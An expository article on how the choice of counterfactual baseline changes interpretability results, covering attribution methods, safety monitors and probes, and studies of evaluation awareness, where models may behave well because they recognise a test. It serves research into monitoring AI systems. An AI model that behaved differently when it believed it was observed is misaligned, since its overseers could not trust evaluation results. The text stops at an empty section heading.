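# How the choice of counterfactual baseline shapes safety-relevant interpretability conclusions

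## What a baseline is and why an explanation needs one

Interpretability research studies how AI models arrive at their outputs, often by comparison. A researcher records a model's output on one input, then records its output on another input, or with part of its internal state replaced, and attributes the change to whatever differed. The *baseline* is the input, set of inputs or internal value with which the researcher compares the case to be explained. The researcher has to choose a baseline, and a different choice can lead to a different explanation of the same behaviour.

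Suppose an AI model is deployed with a monitor, a system that flags harmful requests. A user asks for help growing a virus, the monitor flags the request, and an engineer wants to know why. "Because it concerns viruses" explains why the monitor flagged this request rather than one for a cake recipe, which would have passed. It doesn't explain why the monitor flagged this request rather than a school question about how viruses replicate, which also concerns viruses but would have passed. The engineer's question is incomplete until she specifies which other request she is comparing this one with.

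Deployed systems raise the same issue. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests, sent those queries to a less capable model, so "it was about biology" explained nearly any such rerouting. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifiers, and biology-related reroutings fell by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions now mostly go through, so "it was about biology" no longer explains why one biology request was flagged when others weren't, though it still explains why that request was flagged when a tax question wasn't.

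### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on a model's internals. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another, the multilayer perceptron, processes each position further. Both components add their results to a running state for each position, called the residual stream.

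An *activation* is the vector of numbers that some part of the network produces while processing an input. After the last layer, the model converts its final state into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A normalising step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the next token comes from that distribution. To write a longer reply, the model appends the token to the text and runs again.

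A researcher can make comparisons at any of these stages, either by changing the text or by keeping the text and changing an activation. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate *activation patching*, which means replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measuring the change in output. One run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and another on "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum text with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Both prompts ask for a location, so finding which components make the model answer with a city would take a different pair of prompts.

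Monitors can use activations too. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes preparing such monitors for Google's models, notes that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. It also describes harmful cybersecurity requests as very similar to common and valuable defensive ones. For a cybersecurity monitor, it therefore matters in practice whether harmful requests are compared with harmless ones on the same topic or with unrelated ones.

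### A monitor small enough to work by hand

Real monitors have too many parts to follow with pencil and paper, so it helps to have one that does not. Let a toy monitor score each request by the formula

f(a, b) = a · b²

where *a* measures how far the request concerns a dangerous topic and *b* how far it contains an explicit instruction to produce steps or a method. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Request | a | b | Score |
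|---|---|---|---|
| Write out the steps for making a toxin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write out the steps for baking bread | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remarks on the history of toxins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remarks on the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor flags the toxin recipe. If we compare it with the bread recipe, (0,1), the topic explains the score, because both requests contain an explicit instruction and only the topic differs. If we compare it with the remarks on history, (1,0), the instruction explains the score, because the topic is the same and only the instruction differs. Both explanations are correct, but each answers a question about a different comparison.

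Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the idea formally for a family of methods that produce *attributions*, numbers that measure how much of an output to credit to each input feature or component. Such a method takes the input *x* and a baseline input *x′*. It treats a feature as absent by switching it to its value in *x′*, and the attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the toxin recipe, that total is 1 whichever row of the table serves as *x′*. The topic gets the whole total if *x′* is the bread recipe, and the instruction gets it if *x′* is the history remarks. If *x′* is the weather remarks, (0,0), both features differ and neither alone would have raised the score, so the split also depends on the attribution method. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, the subjects of the next two sections, divide the total differently.

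The baseline can also be a value other than zero. Resetting only the topic to one half lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, while resetting only the instruction to one half lowers it to 0.25, because the formula squares the instruction. The instruction therefore appears more important with a baseline of one half, although the two features appear equally important with a baseline of zero.

The formula a·b² fully describes the toy monitor's mechanism without a baseline. But the engineer asked about one request, and she can't tell from the formula which of that request's features to mention in an explanation. A real network's full description is its billions of parameters, which helps her even less.

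### Contrastive explanation

Philosophers of science made this point long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The reply "because he was hungry" explains why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than another fruit in the garden. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast-class. He argues that an account explains something only relative to a contrast-class and a standard of relevance, and that context supplies both. On his view, even an omniscient being's information would not by itself be an explanation, though it would be enough to answer any particular request for one.

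Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative a *foil*. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why India had a famine and other countries did not. Lipton proposes that in many cases the explanation has to cite a cause that was present in the actual case and had no counterpart in the foil. If Egypt had no food reserves either, India's lack of them cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than Egypt. Similarly, the bread recipe in the toy monitor example also contains an explicit instruction, so the instruction cannot explain why the monitor flagged the toxin recipe but not the bread recipe.

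Lipton adds that the second case is usually a stand-in for one that nobody can observe. To learn why Smith fell ill, one would ideally compare him with how he would have been without the illness, but in practice one compares him with Jones. Interpretability researchers are better placed than doctors here, since they can rerun the same model on the same prompt with one thing changed. They still have to choose the replacement. If they remove a dangerous topic from an activation, the activation must still contain some values, and removing the topic does not determine what those values should be.

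People rarely state their foils. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he chose banks over other targets, but not why he robbed at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with this story and tests how listeners infer the intended foil, using 15 short scenarios and 200 participants. The foils people chose correlated more strongly with what they thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what they had expected beforehand (0.58). Four language models did the same task, and their most frequent choice matched the human one in 5 to 12 of the 15 scenarios. When an interpretability result is published without its baseline, readers must likewise infer it, and they may reach different answers.

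*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) brought the philosophical idea into machine learning. Merrick and Taly argue that attributions explain a prediction in contrast to a set of reference inputs, and that whoever wants the explanation should choose those inputs deliberately instead of accepting a software default. For instance, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, one should compare it with essays that received an A−, not with all the essays.

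In their case study, a loan model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. With all applications as the baseline (average default score 0.14), the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applications as the baseline (average 0.05), they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. This shift is modest but real, since sampling error was below 0.001. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution under both baselines, at 0.10 and then 0.11. Changing the baseline therefore left the main reason for the rejection the same, but the other three features no longer appeared irrelevant.

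### Three ways a baseline can matter

So far the baseline has mattered because it changes the question. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) shows how this can affect a real monitor. He built probes for five language models from the difference between their average activations on 100 harmful requests and on 100 everyday harmless ones. He scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test sets, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by topic. At the threshold set beforehand, the probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

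In the toy monitor's terms, these probes seem to have picked up *a* much better than *b*, roughly as expected from a comparison with everyday requests. Classifiers given only the words also lost accuracy, so the weakness is not specific to activations. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs themselves, for three of the models, the probes recovered the distinction. The activations contained the information, but training on the original comparison had done little to make the probes use it.

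A baseline can also push the model *off-distribution*, into inputs or internal states unlike those that normally occur. Suppose someone marks the absence of an instruction in the toy monitor with b = −1, a value no real request has. The formula returns 1 · (−1)² = 1, so the score does not change and the instruction appears not to matter. Something similar can happen inside a network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost activation with the vertical coordinate of the topmost one gives a patched activation r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural activation.

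Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in three widely used intervention methods, but they do not conclude that the methods are invalid. A departure does no harm to claims about behaviour if it does not affect the later layers' computation. It misleads when it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, especially if that pathway produces the output the researcher predicted. How often this happens in practice is unsettled. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways of detecting misleading interventions, cites one group that showed an intervention succeeding through a dormant pathway and another that disputes how common this is.

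Finally, a baseline can bring in an *unintended difference*. A researcher who wants to isolate the instruction should compare the toxin recipe with remarks on toxins, (1,0). If she instead picks harmless text about the weather, (0,0), the score still falls from 1 to 0. She can't tell from the score that the topic changed too, so she may credit the whole drop to the missing instruction. Checking for off-distribution states would not catch the mistake, because the weather text is a natural input, unlike a meaningless value such as b = −1.

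### Safety claims that rest on a comparison

Claims about which component causes a behaviour are the most obvious case. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal inference in interpretability, uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, she can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tried. Neither result justifies claiming that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. The paper makes the same point about *circuits*, the subsets of components said to carry out a behaviour. Removing a circuit shows the effect of that particular kind of removal. *Ablation* means replacing an activation to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zeros, an average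 or a value from another prompt, and these may give different results.

A claim that a probe detects deception depends on the comparison built into its training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, study probes built from *contrast pairs*, pairs of prompts with and without the property of interest. In each pair, the same factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in the other. They trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model and found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, against 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On a larger Llama model, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. Earlier work they review found such probes firing on fiction and role-play, which suggests that the probes had learned an unintended difference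 between the prompts, perhaps between stating facts and making things up. Such a probe could score well on a test of lying and still raise false alarms on fiction.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test and not in real use. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers can try to suppress this recognition with a *steering vector*, a direction that they add to or subtract from the model's activations to change its behaviour, and then see whether the model behaves worse. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one is not enough to show that losing evaluation awareness caused the change, because any sufficiently large change to the activations might disturb the model's behaviour, whatever the direction represents. Researchers also need a second baseline, in which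 they steer the same model by a comparable amount in an irrelevant direction.

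## Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a model's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens of a prompt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it for image, text and chemistry models. Safety researchers have since used it to ask which words lead a language model to treat a prompt as a test. The user has to supply a baseline input, and in small cases one can work out the effect of that choice by hand.

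### From gradients to integrated gradients

The *gradient* of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For the toy monitor, f(a, b) = a · b², the gradient is b² for the topic and 2ab for the instruction. At the toxin recipe, (1,1), these are 1 and 2, so a tiny change in the instruction changes the score about twice as much as an equal change in the topic.

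Gradients need no baseline, but they can miss a feature on which the output depends heavily. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This flattening is called *saturation*, and it also occurs in real networks. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) recorded an image classifier's output as they faded photographs in from black. The score for the correct class rose early and then levelled off, so it barely changed as the photographs neared full brightness.

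Integrated gradients gets round saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α marks the position on a straight path from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), with an equal blend of the two at α = 0.5. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

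The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. A computer can only approximate the integral, by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points, and completeness gives users a way to check the approximation. If the attributions don't add up to the right total, the user needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number between 20 and 300, while Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. Because completeness holds for every baseline, this check can't show whether the baseline was sensible.

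Gradients and integrated gradients can disagree without either being wrong. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast a small chaotic system with known equations, and used those equations to work out what each kind of method should return. They concluded that the methods measure different things rather than approximating a single true explanation.

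### The toy monitor with three baselines

With the toxin recipe as the input and the remarks on the weather, (0,0), as the baseline, both features equal α at position α on the path. The gradient with respect to the topic is then α², which averages 1/3 over the path, and the gradient with respect to the instruction is 2α², which averages 2/3. Each feature increases by 1 from baseline to input, so these averages are also the attributions.

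If the baseline is the bread recipe, (0,1), or the history remarks, (1,0), only one feature changes along the path, so that feature receives all of the attribution, as before.

| Baseline | Credit to topic | Credit to instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Weather remarks (0,0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bread recipe (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| History remarks (1,0) | 0 | 1 |

The zeros come from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which gives no credit to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however steep its gradient. This is right when the baseline is a deliberate contrast, as in Lipton's famine example, but it causes trouble when the baseline value is supposed to mean that the feature is absent and the input actually has that value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar reading of zero, which would be fatal. A model may rate this patient as high-risk because of that reading,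 but with an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit.

The choice of baseline can also matter when an engineer wants to know why a monitor let something through. The remarks on the history of toxins score 0. With the weather remarks as the baseline, both features get zero credit, so she learns nothing about why the toxin remarks passed. With the toxin recipe as the baseline, the instruction gets −1 and the topic gets 0, so she can see that the remarks passed because they lacked an instruction. She needs a baseline that contains the missing cue to explain a missed detection.

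### Options for images

Most of the debate about baselines has concerned images, where the default is solid black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly all of the output. A black image usually meets this condition. They add that a low score is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of something else could also score zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect that photograph.

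With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels no credit. When Sturmfels and colleagues explained a classifier's recognition of a killer whale, the black parts of the animal were not highlighted. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises a different objection, that a fully black image is an outlier for most trained models, so explanations relative to it may not be relevant.

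An all-zero baseline can represent black or white, depending on how pixel values are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two networks for reading handwritten digits. One received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift, so the two gave the same answer for every digit. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients produced different attributions for the two networks, because zero stood for black in the first encoding and white in the second. Using the darkest value in the data as the baseline removed the discrepancy. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern. Even with the black baseline, the checkerboard appeared in the attributions, although it had no effect on the predictions.

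Several other images can stand in for missing information. A uniform image in the data's mean colour is less extreme than black, but pixels of that colour then get no credit, instead of black ones. A blurred copy of the input matches most people's idea of an image with its information removed. However, blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so they get little credit and edges get a lot. Random noise doesn't systematically ignore any one colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance, and the SmoothTaylor paper calls noise an unseen outlier too. Another option is to give every pixel the permitted value furthest from its own. No pixel would then lose credit for being too close to the baseline, but the baseline would contain a lot of information about the original image, so it would represent missing information poorly.

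In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how well such replacements remove information and how far they push images off-distribution. No commonly used replacement did well on both. When they filled entire images with replacement values, the classifier still confidently predicted a class for most of them, so an image that looks empty to a person may still carry information for the model.

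#### Averaging over real inputs

Users can avoid inventing an empty input by using many real inputs as baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues proposed *expected gradients* in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). The method averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a dataset, usually the training data, so no single pixel value is automatically treated as unimportant. To estimate this average, a user draws a real input, picks a random point on the path from it to the input being explained, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the two inputs, then averages the results over many draws. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average score of the baselines, though Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum took more samples to converge than with a single baseline.

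Averaging over a dataset of baselines still requires choosing the dataset. Averaging over the three baselines in the toy table gives 4/9 to the topic and 5/9 to the instruction. Suppose instead that the monitor runs on a cooking site where nine requests in ten resemble the bread recipe and the rest resemble the weather remarks. The topic's share is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93. In a general chat service, the proportions might be reversed, and the topic's share would fall to 0.4. The monitor and the flagged request are the same in both cases, as were the loan model and the borrower in Merrick and Taly's example.

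Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often gives too much credit to an image's background. They instead draw baselines from training images for which the model's outputs resemble its output on the input being explained. That may suit attribution maps for images, but it would be an odd choice for a monitor, because the engineer could end up comparing a flagged request with other flagged requests, leaving little difference in score to explain.

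#### Defining the baseline by the model's output

Some recent proposals define neutrality by the model's prediction rather than the input's appearance. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. But different boundary points can give opposite attributions. If the toy monitor flags anything above 0.5, both (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.71) lie on the boundary to within rounding. Using the first as the baseline gives all the credit for the toxin recipe to the topic, while using the second gives it all to the instruction. Morasso and colleagues therefore need another criterion for choosing among boundary points. They have tested their method only on synthetic data.

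*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the maximum-entropy output distribution, which gives every class the same probability, as its reference. The method finds the shortest path from the model's prediction to this uniform distribution, using a standard geometry for probability distributions. It then changes the input in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow that path, and integrates the gradients along the way. This removes the need to choose a colour to represent missing information. The procedure still ends at a particular input, which depends on the steps taken, and completeness holds relative to that input even if the prediction there is not uniform.

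On six image classifiers, FRInGe improved most clearly on one measure of attribution quality and was only competitive on others. Martino and Tschiatschek note that its reference can favour a chosen alternative class instead of being neutral, which restores the explicit contrast of "why this and not that". For a language model, a tie between two candidate answers would make more sense as a reference than uniform probability over the whole vocabulary, which ordinary text almost never produces.

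### How much the choice changes a benchmark score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the baseline in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 classifier. Their method replaces the straight path with one that introduces an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. They compared it with ordinary integrated gradients and with Guided Integrated Gradients, which first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients.

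They scored the methods with DiffID, a measure that Yang and colleagues had introduced. It combines two procedures. *Insertion* starts from an uninformative image and restores pixels in order of attributed importance, most important first, so a good attribution makes the model's confidence rise quickly. *Deletion* starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order, so a good attribution makes confidence fall quickly. DiffID is the average confidence during insertion minus the average confidence during deletion, and higher is better.

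| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black (zero) baseline with a blurred one nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients ranked first among the methods with the mean baseline but last with the blurred one. The scores of Kim and colleagues' own method varied little across baselines, which they rightly present as a sign of robustness. But its lead over ordinary integrated gradients fell from 0.189 with the black baseline to 0.010 with the blurred one, so most of its advantage in this test disappears once the older method gets a better baseline.

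DiffID scores do not establish that blurred baselines give truer explanations, because DiffID itself needs a baseline to replace the pixels it removes. Yang and colleagues use a mean value, and Kim and colleagues do not state what they use. Picard and colleagues showed that this choice can determine which attribution method scores best. For a simple linear model, they proved that integrated gradients is among the best methods under deletion if removed pixels are set to zero, but that plain gradients are best if the procedure adds uniform noise instead. On a real classifier, the deletion rankings changed with the replacement used. The insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution.

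Sturmfels and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2020. In their tests on 1,000 images, the blurred baseline did especially well when they also removed pixels by blurring. They did not name a best baseline. The 2026 results do show that the baseline changed the attributions enough to reverse a ranking of methods.

### What an empty prompt could be

A black image is a valid input to an image model, but text has no obvious equivalent, because even a blank space in a prompt is a token with a meaning. Researchers who want a baseline for "absent" text usually work with the tokens' embeddings instead, and commonly set them all to zero.

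Sundararajan and colleagues justify the zero-vector baseline for text by noting that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, which makes a vector of length zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that, unlike a black image, the zero vector corresponds to no valid input. The argument of Kindermans and colleagues also applies here. One could add the same vector to every embedding in a model's vocabulary and have the network subtract it in its first step. The model would respond to every text exactly as before, but the zero vector would be at a different position relative to the embeddings, and the attributions could change. The case for zero therefore depends on where training places the embeddings, which can differ between models.

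Some models, including the Phi-3 models, rescale each position's state to a standard size before attention reads it, so an embedding at half strength reaches the first attention component almost unchanged. A path from zero to the full text therefore doesn't introduce the words gradually. Much of the change in output may occur near the start of the path, where a few evenly spaced points can miss it, and this is reason enough to run the completeness check.

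*Padding tokens* are filler that software adds to make texts in a batch equally long. Their advantage as a baseline is that they are real entries in the vocabulary. But models normally run with padding masked so that they ignore it, so a prompt of unmasked padding uses the token in a way that was rare or absent in training. Some models reuse their end-of-text marker as padding, and for them the "empty" prompt resembles a string of finished documents. The mean of all embeddings is typical of the vocabulary in each coordinate, but it averages many thousands of unrelated words and does not correspond to any actual word.

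All of these baselines represent the absence of text. If the question is why a model treats one prompt as a test but another as ordinary use, the natural baseline is the second prompt. The points along the path would still mix token embeddings in ways that never occur in real input, but both endpoints would be real prompts.

### Which tokens reveal a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) used integrated gradients to study how small language models recognise evaluations. They used a language model to generate 300 prompts, in pairs. In one pair, the evaluation version asks for the probability of drawing a heart from a 52-card deck and lists four lettered answers. The ordinary version asks the same thing on behalf of someone adding an exercise to a tutoring app. They wrapped each prompt in an instruction to answer with one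 word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and used integrated gradients to explain the difference between the logits of those two words.

The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns, such as the brackets around multiple-choice options, while the larger one uses more of the context.

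They used a zero-embedding baseline with 50 points on the path. They tried no other baseline and don't list this choice among their limitations. They report neither a completeness check nor the models' output at the baseline. If one model favours "Evaluation" when its embeddings are all zero and the other doesn't, the two percentages measure changes from different starting points.

As Singh and Chaudhary describe the procedure, the whole input, including the instruction, starts from zero, and they discard the instruction's attributions afterwards. The baseline therefore lacks the instruction to choose between "Evaluation" and "Deployment". The prompt's tokens may get credit for effects that depend on the instruction also being present, and their attributions alone need not add up to the change in output.

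The result supports only the narrower claim that, relative to an all-zero input and on these prompts, the attributions were more concentrated in the smaller model. Other evidence in the paper points the same way and doesn't depend on a baseline. When the models explained their verdicts in writing, formatting or artificial-looking content was the main reason in 90% of Phi-3 Mini's responses and 60% of Phi-3 Medium's. But written reasons may not match what a model computes, as Singh and Chaudhary caution, and they don't show which tokens influenced the verdicts.

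The larger gap concerns content that both versions of a prompt share. The words about hearts and card decks can receive credit because they differ from a zero embedding, but they can't explain why the model tells the two versions apart. Suppose, for illustration, that each token contributes a fixed positive amount. In the larger model, let 40 of the 100 units of signal come from shared words outside the top 5% of tokens. With the ordinary version as the baseline, those words cancel out, and the top tokens' share rises from 45% to 45/60, or 75%. If such words account for only 5 units in the smaller model, its share rises from 70% to 70/95, or about 74%. The difference between the models would almost disappear. Nobody has measured the real proportions, but the published percentages are compatible with this outcome.

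A rerun could settle this with little work, since the models are small and the paired prompts already exist. It should hold the instruction fixed at full strength, vary only the prompt inside it, and compare four baselines: zero embeddings, padding tokens, the mean embedding, and the same task phrased as ordinary use. For each baseline, it should report the model's output there, the completeness error, the share of attribution held by the top 5% of tokens, and which tokens those are.

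To use the last baseline, the researchers would have to rewrite the existing pairs so that shared words sit in the same positions, because the straight path matches tokens by position and the pairs differ in length and wording. Several ordinary versions of each task would be better than one, because a single version has its own details, such as the tutoring app, and the attributions would partly reflect the absence of those details.

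If the brackets and answer letters still rank highest under all four baselines, and Phi-3 Mini remains the more concentrated model, the claim about surface patterns becomes much stronger. If the difference in concentration appears with the three empty baselines but disappears when ordinary use is the baseline, the models differ in how they spread credit over a whole text rather than in how they recognise a test. If the three empty baselines disagree with each other, the 70% and 45% figures result partly from using the zero embedding.

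## Deciding what "absent" means in Shapley attribution

Integrated gradients moves all the features gradually from their baseline values to their actual ones. Shapley attribution instead switches features fully on, one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players in a cooperative game. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. To use the method, someone has to decide what the model receives in place of a feature that is switched off.

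### Coalitions and credit

A *coalition* is a set of features that are present, and the *value function* v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of how much v changes when i joins each coalition that lacks it:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition without i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features join in a random order. With two features there are two orders, so a feature's value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. The values add up to v with every feature present minus v with none.

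Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. A 20-word prompt has more than a million, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for this.

The formula takes v as given, but a model cannot run with a feature missing; the toy monitor always needs two numbers. A *fixed baseline* replaces each absent feature with its value in one chosen input. A *marginal* value function draws values for the absent features from a background sample, regardless of the features still present, and averages the resulting outputs. A *conditional* value function also averages over draws, but uses only draws consistent with the features still present. For example, when a request's topic (toxins) is present and its instruction is absent, the marginal version may fill in the instruction value from a bread recipe, while the conditional version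 uses only values from other requests about toxins.

### The toy monitor again

With the weather remarks, (0,0), as a fixed baseline for the toxin recipe, (1,1), the first feature added leaves the score at 0, and the second raises it to 1 and gets the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2, whereas integrated gradients gave 1/3 to the topic and 2/3 to the instruction. Squaring the instruction makes no difference here because, with this baseline, Shapley attribution only sets the instruction to 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither number.

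With the bread recipe, (0,1), as the baseline, the topic again receives all the credit. If the background sample instead contains the weather remarks and the bread recipe in equal parts, v starts at 0 because both score 0. Keeping only the topic gives scores of 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, while keeping only the instruction gives 0. The topic adds 0.5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second.

| What stands in for absent features | Credit to topic | Credit to instruction |
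|---|---|---|
| Weather remarks (0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bread recipe (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row is the average of the two above it, because drawing whole requests from a background sample amounts to repeating the fixed-baseline calculation for each request and averaging the results.

Some software draws the value of each absent feature separately, which can change the total credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with two features that are always equal. For the toy monitor, suppose half the background requests are weather remarks, (0,0), and half are toxin recipes, (1,1). Drawing whole requests gives an average score of 0.5. Separate draws also produce (1,0) and (0,1), which score 0, so the average falls to 0.25. The total credit for a toxin recipe is then 0.75 instead of 0.5, although the background sample is the same.

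### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Suppose a second monitor scores the topic alone, so f = a. In its background data, every request about toxins contains an instruction and no other request does, so a and b are always equal. Half the requests are (1,1) and half are (0,0). The engineer wants to explain why a (1,1) request scores 1.

| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
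| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Topic only | 1 | 1 |
| Instruction only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Marginal draws fill in the topic independently of the instruction, so the topic is 1 only half the time. Conditional draws come only from requests that contain the instruction, which all concern toxins, so the topic is always 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for the topic and 0 for the instruction with marginal draws, and 0.25 for each with conditional draws.

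The score would not fall if the user removed the instruction, because the monitor never reads the instruction. An engineer who saw the conditional values might expect the score to fall.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with real data. They trained a linear model on records from 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The model ignored seven of the features, yet conditional attribution gave all seven some credit. They warn that an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

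### Why the uniqueness theorem does not settle the choice

Researchers often justify Shapley values with a theorem. It proves that they are the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the total.
- A feature that never changes v gets nothing.
- Interchangeable features get equal credit.
- If v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under the two.

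Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this theorem does not single out an attribution method, because it takes v as given. Each way of filling in absent features produces a different v, and the theorem applies to all of them. In the conditional column above, v rises from 0.5 to 1 when the instruction joins first. Giving the instruction credit therefore breaks none of the conditions, even though it never changes the model's output.

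Their alternative is to state the conditions for the model itself. They call the fixed-baseline version *Baseline Shapley* and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of conditions. One added condition is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its credit. Another is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its credit. Integrated gradients has a similar theorem, with a condition about proportional sharing in place of this last one.

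These theorems don't determine which baseline to use. The first two rows of the toy monitor's table are both Baseline Shapley values, but they differ on whether the instruction mattered. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful. To explain a refused loan, for example, a lender could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the attribution goes to things she can change. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over several.

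### Realistic inputs or the model's own computation

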